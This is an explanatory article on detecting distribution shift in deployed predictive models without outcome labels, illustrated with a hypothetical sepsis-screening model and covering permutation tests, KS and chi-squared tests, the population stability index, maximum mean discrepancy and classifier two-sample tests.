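# Statistical detection of distribution shift without outcome labels

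## What is distribution shift, and what can be tested without outcome labels?

Distribution shift occurs when the patients, transactions or images a predictive model is applied to follow a different probability distribution from those used to train and validate it. Such a shift can severely reduce the model's accuracy or have no effect on it. The direct way to find out is to compare predictions with actual outcomes, but in many applications outcomes become available late, for only some cases, or never. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have therefore developed methods to detect possible problems from the model's inputs and outputs, which are available immediately.

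In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records, had built the model, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, attributes the shutdown to spurious alerts. COVID-19 had changed who was in the hospital, and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed too.

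In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later compared alerts in the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. But the hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even an accurate model would have alerted on a larger share of them. The letter may well be right that the alerts were spurious, but the study did not measure accuracy, so we can tell from it that the patients and the model's outputs changed, but not whether the model got worse.

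### Why the labels are missing

The label is the true outcome that the model tries to predict. To check the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, had to work out from the records which patients had developed sepsis. Their rule required a body-fluid culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and a marked worsening in an organ-function score, all within set time limits of one another. Much of that evidence does not yet exist when the model computes its score, which it does every 15 minutes.

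Sepsis is an easy case because the evidence arrives within days. Prati and de Faria (2026) note in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that a bank may wait weeks for the chargeback that confirms a fraud. A lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted, so the model's own decisions limit which outcomes can be observed. One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reported a delay of at least two weeks on all feedback, and another's organisation paid freelancers to label about 20 data points a day by hand. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a further difficulty in clinics, where the system's recommendation can change the outcome. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, a correct warning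 is recorded as a false one. Hospitals can extract substitute labels from documents such as radiology reports, but this adds a second source of error.

Delay alone can disable a monitor that depends on labels. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated an alarm for a mental-health classifier that fires when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls more than 5% below its baseline. With instant labels, the alarm fired soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several simulated steps, and with labels a month late, it never fired. The last result was nearly guaranteed because a month took up 18 of the 20 simulated steps, but a real monitor has the same problem whenever harm builds up faster than outcomes arrive.

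### Covariate, label and concept shift in one screening model

The training or validation data came from the source distribution, *P*, and the data the model receives in use come from the target distribution, *Q*. Each case has an input *x* and an outcome *y*. Unlabelled data from *Q* contain only the inputs.

A hypothetical sepsis screening model has one input, whether the patient has a fever. It predicts a sepsis risk of 0.30 for patients with a fever and 0.05 for those without, and it alerts on every fever. Among 1,000 source patients, 60 of the 200 with a fever have sepsis, as do 40 of the 800 without one.

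Four notions describe how well such a model does:

- Accuracy is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random septic patient gets a higher score than a random non-septic one, where a tie counts as half. A value of 0.5 is chance.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Lower is better.
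- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the patients with a stated risk of 0.30, 30% should turn out to have sepsis.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome given the input does not, so *P*(*x*) ≠ *Q*(*x*) but *P*(*y*|*x*) = *Q*(*y*|*x*). This happens if the hospital admits more feverish patients, 400 in 1,000 instead of 200, and the risk of sepsis stays the same for patients with and without a fever. Under *label shift*, the frequency of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs within each outcome class does not, so *P*(*y*) ≠ *Q*(*y*) but *P*(*x*|*y*) = *Q*(*x*|*y*). For example, an outbreak doubles the sepsis rate from 10% to 20%, and septic patients are as likely to have a fever as before. Under *concept shift*, the probability of an outcome given the input changes, so *P*(*y*|*x*)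 ≠ *Q*(*y*|*x*). In a pure case, the number of fevers stays at 200 but a virus becomes their main cause, so only 10% of feverish patients have sepsis.

| Per 1,000 patients | Fevers (= alerts) | Septic patients | Sepsis rate with fever | Sepsis rate without fever | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 200 | 100 | 30% | 5% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.080 |
| Covariate shift | 400 | 150 | 30% | 5% | 69% | 0.74 | 0.113 |
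| Label shift | 244 | 200 | 49% | 11% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.144 |
| Concept shift | 200 | 60 | 10% | 5% | 78% | 0.57 | 0.064 |

The covariate shift doubles the alerts and lowers accuracy by 13 points, because there are now more feverish patients and they are harder to classify. The predicted risks are still exactly right. The label shift leaves AUROC unchanged but breaks the calibration, so the model still predicts a risk of 0.30 for a group in which 49% have sepsis. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) illustrates the same effect with a model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate that understates risk at a hospital with a 20% rate. It also cites a real example, a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury whose ranking of patients held up while their calibration drifted.

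In the concept shift row, inputs and outputs look exactly as they did before, so no test on either can detect the shift, even though two thirds of the correct alerts have gone. The Brier score improves because missed septic patients and feverish patients with sepsis both weigh heavily in it, and the second group has shrunk. Deciding whether a model "got worse" therefore requires a performance measure and a tolerance. From here on, a shift is called harmful if it worsens a stated measure by more than a stated tolerance.

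Measured performance also depends on how the labels are defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 for the same model under three accepted definitions of sepsis. A hospital that changed its definition between two audits could see the model's AUROC fall by a similar amount even if its patients had not changed.

Real shifts seldom fit a single type. The Michigan letter describes simultaneous changes in the patient population and in what fever meant. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that even a single change can satisfy the conditions of both covariate and label shift unless one adds a further condition. A bigger problem in practice is that one cannot tell from data without target labels which of the two has occurred, as *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states.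 Suppose the hospital sees 244 fevers in 1,000 patients. About 200 patients have sepsis if the cause is the outbreak, but only about 111 do if it is a covariate shift. The unlabelled records are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge.

Terms also differ between fields. Researchers who study data streams often call a change in the inputs "virtual drift" and a change in the outcome given the input "real drift". Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data.

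### How a hypothesis test works

Two batches of data never match exactly, even when they come from the same distribution, so a two-sample test checks whether they differ by more than chance would plausibly produce. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the usual set-up, with labelled data from the source and unlabelled data from the target. The *null hypothesis* is that the inputs of both follow the same distribution. The analyst picks a *statistic*, a number that tends to be large when the distributions differ. For the screening model, it could be the difference between the shares of source and target patients who have a fever.

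The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one. When the p-value is at or below a *significance level* fixed in advance, often 0.05, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and the monitor raises an alarm. That level caps the rate of alarms when nothing has changed. The p-value measures neither the size of the shift nor the probability that there is no shift.

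For some statistics theory supplies the p-value. A *permutation test* supplies one for almost any statistic, by a simple argument. If both batches come from one distribution, then it is an accident which observation carries the tag "source" and which the tag "target", and any other assignment of the tags was just as likely. So the analyst does the following:

1. Compute the statistic on the real data.
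2. Pool the two batches, shuffle the tags at random and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle *m* times and count the number of times, *b*, that the shuffled statistic is at least as large as the real one.
4. Report (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) as the p-value.

If 200 of 1,000 source patients and 244 of 1,000 target patients have a fever, the gap is 4.4 percentage points. If 20 of 999 shuffles produce a gap at least that wide in either direction, the p-value is 21/1,000, or 0.021, so a test at level 0.05 raises an alarm.

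The added ones look like pedantry, but Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed what happens without them. The plain fraction *b*/*m* is an unbiased estimate of the ideal p-value and still gives too many false rejections. By their formula, a test at level 0.01 with 100 shuffles rejects a true null hypothesis about 2% of the time, twice the nominal rate. The damage grows when an analyst runs many tests: among 30,000 genes with no real differences, 1,000 shuffles each would give about 30 p-values of exactly zero, which no later correction can undo. A monitor with a separate test on every input variable runs the same risk on a smaller scale. (The formula with the added ones is exact when the shuffles are all distinct and none reproduces the original data; with repeats allowed it errs slightly on the cautious side.)

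*Power* is the probability that a test raises an alarm when there is a shift of a stated kind and size. It depends heavily on the amount of data. If the true fever rate rises from 20% to 24.4%, a test at level 0.05 has a power of about 12% with 100 patients in each batch, 67% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 5,000, according to a standard approximation. So when a test with only 100 patients in each batch raises no alarm, that is almost no evidence that the fever rate has stayed the same.

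A permutation test assumes little about the shape of the data, but it assumes that under the null hypothesis the observations are independent and come from one distribution. Hospital data can easily violate this assumption. In the 2026 validation, the median patient at Michigan received 93 scores in a single stay. Treating each score as a separate observation would count one long-stay patient as dozens of people and make the p-values far too small. It is safer to treat each patient or each stay as one observation.

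### Reference window and monitoring window

In a running system, the source batch is a *reference window* of data from validation or from a period when the model was known to work, and the target batch is a *monitoring window* of recent data. The monitor repeats the comparison as the monitoring window moves forward. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that data are independent and come from one distribution within each window, but not across time. This is a reasonable compromise, but the assumption fails when the distribution changes inside a window.

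A short monitoring window holds few cases and gives little power, while a long one mixes old data with new. In the 24-hospital count, 15% of patients set off alerts two weeks after the week of the first COVID-19 case. A four-week window ending that week would have averaged under 11%, compared with the usual 9%. An abrupt change soon fills the window, but a gradual one may develop over months. Seasonal change recurs every year, so a reference window from July will make an ordinary January look like a shift.

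### What an alarm is about

Guan and colleagues' review separates monitoring methods into those that compare inputs, those that compare outputs, and those that compare a performance measure with its value at validation. The first two test whether the data or the model's outputs changed, and they need no labels. The third tests whether the model got worse, which requires labels or, if only unlabelled data are available, further assumptions.

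Dolin and colleagues use different null hypotheses for a change in the data and a decline in performance. For a change in the data, the null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal. For a decline in performance, it is that the chosen measure has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which clinicians should set at the smallest drop that matters to patients. In their scheme, a significant shift leads to a test of performance, so in the concept-shift row of the table the input test would never give a reason to test performance. They also include a test for concept shift, but it compares inputs and outcomes jointly and therefore needs labels too.

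The third question can be answered concretely when labels are available. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the change over time led to one more missed case and seven more false positives. No such figures are given for the Michigan shutdown.

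Unwanted alarms are of two kinds, which need different remedies. A *false alarm* occurs when the distribution has not changed. Its rate is the significance level, so a monitor that runs one valid test a week at level 0.05 will produce between two and three a year on average, and a stricter level will produce fewer. A *harmless alarm* comes from a real shift that leaves performance intact. Rabanser and colleagues call such shifts benign and observe that distributions shift constantly in practice. If the fever rate in the screening example rises from 20% to 22%, accuracy drops by 1.3 points, which is within a tolerance of two points. With 10,000 patients in each window, a test at level 0.05 will still correctly detect the change in inputs and raise an alarm about 93% of the time. More data makes harmless alarms more frequent, and a stricter significance level reduces them only by lowering the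 test's power against harmful shifts of the same size.

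## How do univariate and kernel tests compare two batches of inputs?

The screening model had a single yes-or-no input, so we could compare source and target patients by the difference between two shares. A real patient record usually holds dozens of continuous measurements, such as temperature, and dozens of categories, such as the admitting ward. Univariate tests compare the two batches one feature at a time, while kernel tests compare all features together using a measure of similarity between records.

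### Kolmogorov-Smirnov and chi-squared tests

For a continuous feature, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of a batch with a value of at most *t*. The KS statistic is the widest gap between the two batches' curves:

*D* = max over *t* of |*F*_P(*t*) − *F*_Q(*t*)|

If 20% of source patients and 24.4% of target patients have a temperature above 38 °C, the curves are 4.4 percentage points apart at that value, so *D* is at least 0.044. With 1,000 patients in each batch, a KS test at level 0.05 raises an alarm only if the largest gap exceeds about 0.061. If the curves differ most at 38 °C, the test raises no alarm, although the permutation test on the same fever shares gave a p-value of 0.021. The KS test is less sensitive at any particular temperature because it has to allow for chance gaps at all of them, but the analyst does not have to know beforehand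 where the change will be.

When two batches come from the same continuous distribution, the distribution of the KS statistic does not depend on the shape of the feature, so the same critical values work for every continuous feature. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* that this is not true for discrete data. For unordered categories, such as whether a customer applied for a loan by phone or at a branch, the KS statistic has no clear meaning.

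The chi-squared test compares the two batches on a categorical input. The analyst pools the batches, works out how many cases each batch would have in each category if both had the pooled shares, and adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over every category in both batches. In the fever example, the pooled share is 22.2%, so each batch should contain 222 patients with a fever and 778 without. The observed fever counts of 200 and 244 give a statistic of 5.60, which exceeds the critical value of 3.84 for two categories at level 0.05. The p-value is 0.018. The critical value rises with the number of categories, to 16.92 for ten. These critical values are approximations that require an expected count of about five or more for every category in each batch.

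### The population stability index and its cut-offs

Banks mostly use neither test. They use the population stability index (PSI), which many monitoring tools for machine learning have adopted. If *p*ⱼ and *q*ⱼ are the shares of the source and target batches in category *j*, then

PSI = Σⱼ (*q*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ) ln(*q*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ)

To calculate the population stability index for a continuous feature, analysts first divide the feature into bins, often ten with equal shares of the reference data. Potgieter and colleagues trace the index and its cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. Under these cut-offs, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 means the bank may have to rebuild the model.

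PSI is a distance, not a test, because these cut-offs do not depend on the amount of data. However, it can be turned into a test using a result from the credit-risk literature, which Ba (2026) takes up in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*. With *n* source cases, *m* target cases and no shift, PSI multiplied by *nm*/(*n* + *m*) approximately follows the same chi-squared distribution as the test above. In the fever example, PSI is 0.0112 and *nm*/(*n* + *m*) = 500, which gives 5.6, almost exactly the chi-squared statistic. The change is statistically significant, but it calls for no action by Lewis's cut-offs. Even a doubling of fevers from 20% to 40%, which lowered the screening model's accuracy by 13 points, gives a PSI of only 0.196.

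Small batches, by contrast, can produce a high PSI even without a shift. With ten categories, 100 cases in each batch and no shift, the formula implies an average PSI of 0.18. PSI will exceed 0.10 about 83% of the time and 0.25 about 19% of the time. Ba's cut-offs for a 5% false-alarm rate are 0.338 for two batches of 100 and 0.034 for two batches of 1,000. A reference batch of 1,000 and a monitoring batch of 100 still require a cut-off of 0.186, so a large reference batch cannot fully make up for a small monitoring batch.

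*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census income data with 14 features. Every daily batch was drawn from the reference distribution, so any alarm was false. With an alarm at a PSI above 0.2, false alarms occurred on all 30 days at 50 cases a day, on 29 days at 100 cases, and on 1.6 days on average at 200. For one feature with ten even bins and a large reference sample, the chi-squared formula predicts false alarms on about 35% of days at 50 cases and 2% at 100. The simulated rates were probably higher because of the number of features and the rare categories.

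PSI handles rare categories poorly because its logarithm is infinite when a category is empty in one batch. Software often replaces the zero with a tiny share, but the result then depends on the share chosen. *Harbormaster*, a maritime anomaly-detection system described in a 2026 paper of that name, uses a floor of one in a million. With that floor, a bin that held 10% of the reference data and is now empty would add about 1.15 to PSI, more than four times the highest cut-off. With 50 current cases and ten equally filled bins, at least one bin will be empty by chance about 5% of the time. For such data, Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related distance that stays finite when a category is empty.

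Ba also warns against treating the reference shares as exact when they come from a sample. With five categories and two batches of equal size, this mistake raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 31%.

### Many features at once

Fourteen independent tests at level 0.05 produce at least one false alarm 51% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests, *K*, and raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/*K*. The probability of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the tests' individual false-alarm probabilities, so the overall rate is at most α however the features depend on one another, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction.

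The correction reduces the power to detect real shifts. If fever is one of 100 features, the chance of detecting its rise with 1,000 patients in each batch falls from 67% to about 14%. Strongly correlated features make the correction stricter than necessary. With 100 copies of one feature, for example, the real false-alarm rate would be 0.05% instead of 5%. Ba uses the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and compares the *i*-th smallest with *i*α/*K*. This procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features if the features are independent or positively dependent.

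No correction helps if the change is in the relationship between features. Suppose a hospital records fever and low blood pressure:

| Per 100 patients | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and low blood pressure | 15 | 4 |
| Fever only | 5 | 16 |
| Low blood pressure only | 5 | 16 |
| Neither | 75 | 64 |

In both batches 20 patients have a fever and 20 have low blood pressure, so every test on a single feature compares 20% with 20%. But the two signs used to occur together and are now independent. If we treat the four combinations as the categories of one feature, PSI is 0.42. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests merging variables in this way. Merging works for two features, but 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and nearly all would be empty in any realistic batch.

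### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares batches using a *kernel*, a function *k*(*a*, *b*) that measures the similarity of two records, and needs no categories. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as records get farther apart.

A valid kernel must be positive definite, which means there is a map φ from records to vectors such that *k*(*a*, *b*) is the inner product of φ(*a*) and φ(*b*). Each coordinate of φ is a function of the record. If the coordinates were temperature and temperature squared, the average of φ over a batch would contain the mean temperature and the mean squared temperature, so two batches with the same mean temperature but different spread would have different averages. For a Gaussian kernel, φ has infinitely many coordinates, some of which combine several features.

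The *mean embedding* of a distribution is the average of φ over it, written μ_P for the source and μ_Q for the target. MMD is the distance between the two mean embeddings. Squaring it gives

MMD² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩

An inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products. If *X* and *X*′ are independent source records and *Z* and *Z*′ independent target records, this gives

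MMD² = E *k*(*X*, *X*′) + E *k*(*Z*, *Z*′) − 2 E *k*(*X*, *Z*)

The formula no longer contains the infinitely long vectors, only similarities between records. If the distributions are equal, records from different batches are as similar on average as records from the same batch, and the terms cancel. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) gives an equivalent definition that explains the name. MMD is the largest difference between a function's mean under *P* and its mean under *Q*, across a certain class of functions, each limited in size by the kernel.

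With source records *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and target records *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ, the unbiased estimator replaces each expectation by an average over pairs:

MMD²ᵤ = [1/(*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + [1/(*m*(*m* − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} *k*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) − [2/(*nm*)] Σ_{i,j} *k*(*x*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)

The condition *i* ≠ *j* leaves out each record's similarity to itself, which would inflate the within-batch averages.

A small example uses the kernel exp(−(*a* − *b*)²), the source sample {0, 1} and the target sample {3, 4}. Each batch has one pair, at distance 1, with a similarity of e⁻¹ = 0.3679. The four pairs across batches have distances 3, 4, 2 and 3, and their average similarity is 0.0046. The estimate is

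0.3679 + 0.3679 − 2 × 0.0046 = 0.726

This is large for a quantity that cannot exceed 2, and the samples do not even overlap. For a p-value, we can list all six ways to assign two of the four points to the source:

| Split of the points | Assignments | MMD²ᵤ |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 4} | 2 | 0.73 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 4} | 2 | −0.38 |
| {0, 4} and {1, 3} | 2 | −0.35 |

An unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative, since it must average zero when there is no shift. Two of the six assignments, the real one and the same one with the batches swapped, produce a value at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. Changing the values of the four points could not produce a smaller p-value, because swapping the batches never changes the estimate. The minimum is 2/20 with three points in each batch and 2/70, or 0.029, with four, so a permutation test on equal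 batches needs at least eight points in total to reach 0.05.

### What the kernel can and cannot detect

Some kernels miss certain shifts no matter how much data there is. If *k*(*a*, *b*) is the ordinary inner product of two records, φ leaves each record unchanged and MMD is the distance between the mean vectors. In the blood pressure example the means are equal, so MMD is zero. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²) on the same two features, coded 0 and 1, gives an MMD² of 0.019.

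A kernel is *characteristic* if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are both characteristic, as *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) notes. With a characteristic kernel, the test's power to detect any fixed shift approaches 100% as the batches grow, but this guarantee does not specify how large the batches have to be.

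In practice that depends heavily on the *bandwidth* σ in the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²/2σ²), which sets the distance at which two records stop counting as similar. In the four-point example, every similarity is nearly 0 with a bandwidth of 0.1 and nearly 1 with a bandwidth of 1,000, so in both cases the estimate is close to zero for every assignment. The *median heuristic* sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of points, here 2.5, which raises the estimate to 0.86.

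The heuristic is a sensible default, but it fails if the shift occurs on a much smaller scale than the overall spread of the data. Researchers often try out new tests on Blob, an artificial data set made up of a grid of tight clusters. The source and target differ only in the shape of the clusters, but the median distance reflects the spacing of the grid, and a kernel that wide blurs the shapes.

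### Computing time

The estimator compares every record with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size. Two batches of 1,000 contain about 2 million pairs, and two batches of 10,000 contain about 200 million. The full table of similarities for the larger case takes up 3.2 gigabytes at the usual precision. A permutation test can reuse the table but must add up its entries again for every shuffle. Rabanser and colleagues stopped their kernel tests at 1,000 target samples for this reason, while their other tests went up to 10,000.

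Random features reduce the computing time. A Gaussian kernel equals the average of cos(*w*·(*a* − *b*)) over random vectors *w* from a normal distribution. An analyst can draw a few hundred such vectors, use them to convert each record into a few hundred cosines and sines, and compute the distance between the two batches' average vectors. Computing time then grows in proportion to the number of records. The approximation loses some power because a fixed set of cosines cannot distinguish all distributions. The number of random vectors has to grow with the data to restore the characteristic kernel's guarantee of distinguishing them.

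*A Semi-Supervised Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2026) avoids shuffling by constructing a statistic that follows a normal distribution in large samples, so the p-value comes from a formula. The method also uses additional unlabelled data and, in various scenarios, has provably more power than its counterpart that doesn't use that data.

### Loss of power in high dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues warn that kernel tests lose power badly as the number of features grows, citing *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Ramdas and colleagues, 2014). This matters for images and long records, where kernel tests are appealing because the formula looks the same for one feature and for a thousand. Ramdas and colleagues argued that power falls when features are added but the total size of the shift stays the same. In their view, the tests had seemed unaffected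 only because the shifts in earlier experiments became easier to detect as researchers added features.

A test based on the distance between the two batches' mean vectors loses power as unchanged features are added, because they add only noise to the distance. For example, suppose each batch has 100 cases, the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of one feature shifts by half a standard deviation. The test has a power of 94% if this is the only feature, 22% if there are 100 features and 9% if there are 1,000. A Gaussian kernel test with the median bandwidth behaves roughly the same way when there are many features, because all records are then almost equally far apart.

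Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction do better here, detecting the shift about 52% of the time with 100 features and 30% with 1,000. But if the same total shift is spread evenly over 100 features, each moves by only 0.05 standard deviations. The separate tests then detect the shift about 9% of the time, while a test of the distance between means detects it 22% of the time. Which approach is more powerful depends on whether the shift is concentrated or diffuse, which the analyst rarely knows in advance.

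One fix is to learn the kernel from data. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu et al., 2020) proposes splitting each batch in half. The first half is used to train a neural network that transforms the records to maximize the ratio of the estimated MMD² to its standard deviation, which determines the test's power in large samples. The permutation test is then run on the second half. The split is necessary because a kernel chosen to separate two particular batches will separate them even if there is no shift. However, it leaves only half of the data for the test, which is most harmful when the monitoring window is already short.

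The other fix is to combine several kernels. MMDAgg, a test by Schrab and colleagues, computes MMD with a range of bandwidths on all the data and rejects the null hypothesis if any value exceeds its threshold. It uses the shuffled data to set thresholds that hold the overall false-alarm rate at α. A Bonferroni correction would be too strict, because neighbouring bandwidths give similar results. The analyst no longer has to guess the scale of the shift, but at least one of the kernels must still suit it.

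Recent methods combine the two ideas. *DUAL* (2025) learns several kernels and rewards differences between them, on the reasoning that kernels sensitive to the same features of the data add little to one another. It then selects among them and adjusts the p-value for the selection. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) compares two stages of a process like those that image generators use to turn one distribution into another, instead of comparing kernel averages. It combines several such comparisons using their ranks among the permutations. Its trials on Blob data use samples of 90 to 360, a realistic size for a monitoring window. But Blob data is artificial and two-dimensional, so success on it is weak evidence that the method would work on hospital records.

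### Statistical significance and the size of a shift

For two batches of *n* cases each, the chi-squared statistic is roughly *n*/2 times PSI, so any difference, however small, becomes significant once *n* is large enough. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank with 100,000 customers in each batch, whose share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. It reports a p-value of 0.15%, which treats the original share as exact. Allowing for chance in both batches raises the p-value to about 2.5%, which is still significant at the usual 5% level, although hardly any banker would rebuild a model over such a change.

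An *effect size* describes how large a difference is without reference to the number of cases. PSI is one example, and the *overlap* is another. The overlap is the sum, over all categories, of the smaller of the two batches' shares. An overlap of 80% means that a fifth of the cases in one batch would have to change category for the batches to match. Du Pisanie and colleagues favour this measure because it is easy to explain.

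| Change in one share | PSI | Overlap | p-value, 1,000 per batch | p-value, 100,000 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 50% to 50.5% | 0.0001 | 99.5% | 0.82 | 0.025 |
| Fever, 20% to 22% | 0.002 | 98% | 0.27 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| Fever, 20% to 24.4% | 0.011 | 95.6% | 0.018 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| Fever, 20% to 40% | 0.196 | 80% | below 10⁻²⁰ | below 10⁻²⁰ |

With 100,000 cases, the p-value no longer distinguishes a slight rise in fevers from a doubling. Lu and colleagues found the same when they compared patients' age, sex and type of cancer between years in a US cancer registry with more than 240,000 patients a year. Most chi-squared tests were significant even after a Bonferroni correction, but Cramér's V, an effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was never above 0.09. They also report a PSI of 2.96 for the change in age between 2000 and 2016, but they mistakenly used percentages instead of proportions,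 and the usual formula gives 0.03.

The effect size cannot replace the p-value either. Two batches of 100 from the same distribution had an average PSI of 0.18, so an estimated effect in a small sample may be entirely due to chance. *Harbormaster* flags a feature if PSI is at least 0.25, or if PSI is at least 0.1 and a KS test gives a p-value below 0.05. The second condition is sensible, but the first ignores sample size and would often cause false alarms in small windows.

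Potgieter and colleagues test the null hypothesis that no category's share has moved by more than a tolerance δ, which the bank chooses. They measure the chi-squared distance from the reference shares and take the critical value from the least favourable distribution within the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the rise from 50% to 50.5% would cause an alarm only if chance exaggerated it, whatever the sample size. A rise to 52% would almost certainly cause one with 100,000 customers.

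Choosing the margin still requires knowing the model and how it is used, because an effect size computed from inputs measures only how far the inputs have moved. In the outbreak that raised fevers from 20% to 24.4%, the overlap was 95.6%, but the number of septic patients doubled.

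## How can a classifier act as a shift test, and which representation should it see?

Most of the tests in the previous section compare two batches by a statistic that the analyst fixes in advance, such as the widest gap between two curves or an average similarity. A classifier two-sample test instead trains a model to tell source records from target records and checks whether it succeeds on held-out records. The analyst no longer has to guess where the difference lies, but still has to choose how to represent the records, a choice that matters just as much for kernel and univariate tests.

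### The test step by step

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure for two batches of equal size:

1. Tag every source record 0 and every target record 1, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the tag.
4. Compute the share of held-out records whose tag it predicts correctly.
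5. Compare this accuracy with chance.

The tags only record which batch a case came from, so the test needs no outcome labels. Researchers often call the trained model a *domain classifier* to distinguish it from the model they are monitoring.

If there is no shift, a record's content carries no information about its tag, and the number of correct predictions has the same distribution as the number of heads in as many fair coin flips. Suppose the classifier is right on 116 of 200 held-out records, or 58%. A fair coin does at least that well with probability 0.014, so a test at level 0.05 raises an alarm. With 50 held-out records, the same accuracy means 29 correct predictions and a p-value of 0.16. To raise an alarm, the classifier needs at least 32 correct predictions out of 50 (64%), compared with 113 out of 200 (56.5%).

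The accuracy is also an effect size. For two batches of equal size, no classifier can exceed an accuracy of 1 minus half the overlap. When fevers rose from 20% to 24.4%, the overlap was 95.6%, so a classifier that uses only fever can be right at most 52.2% of the time.

Monitoring batches are rarely equal in size. With 10,000 source records and 1,000 target records, a classifier that labels every record "source" is 91% accurate without detecting any difference between the batches. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* by averaging the error rates in the two batches, which makes chance performance 50% whatever the ratio of batch sizes.

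The split also has to keep related records, such as all those from one patient, on the same side. If a patient contributes 90 records to the target batch and they end up on both sides, the classifier can learn to recognise the patient and beat chance even when there is no shift.

### What splitting costs

A domain classifier needs separate records for training and testing for the same reason as a learned kernel, and this reduces power. With 1,000 patients in each batch, a direct comparison of fever rates had a 67% chance of detecting the rise to 24.4%. If half of the patients go to training, the classifier test has a power of about 40% under the approximation in Lopez-Paz and Oquab, even if the classifier finds the best rule.

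The test's power depends on the size of the held-out set and on how far the classifier's accuracy exceeds chance. A flexible classifier finds more of the complicated differences that a simple one misses, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer records for the test. The amount of training data needed also depends on the shift. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated shifts in a set of 130,486 retinal images. With 500 test images, a classifier trained on 500 images always detected a change in image quality. For a shift in patient sex, which is not visible to the eye in such images, the classifier needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%.

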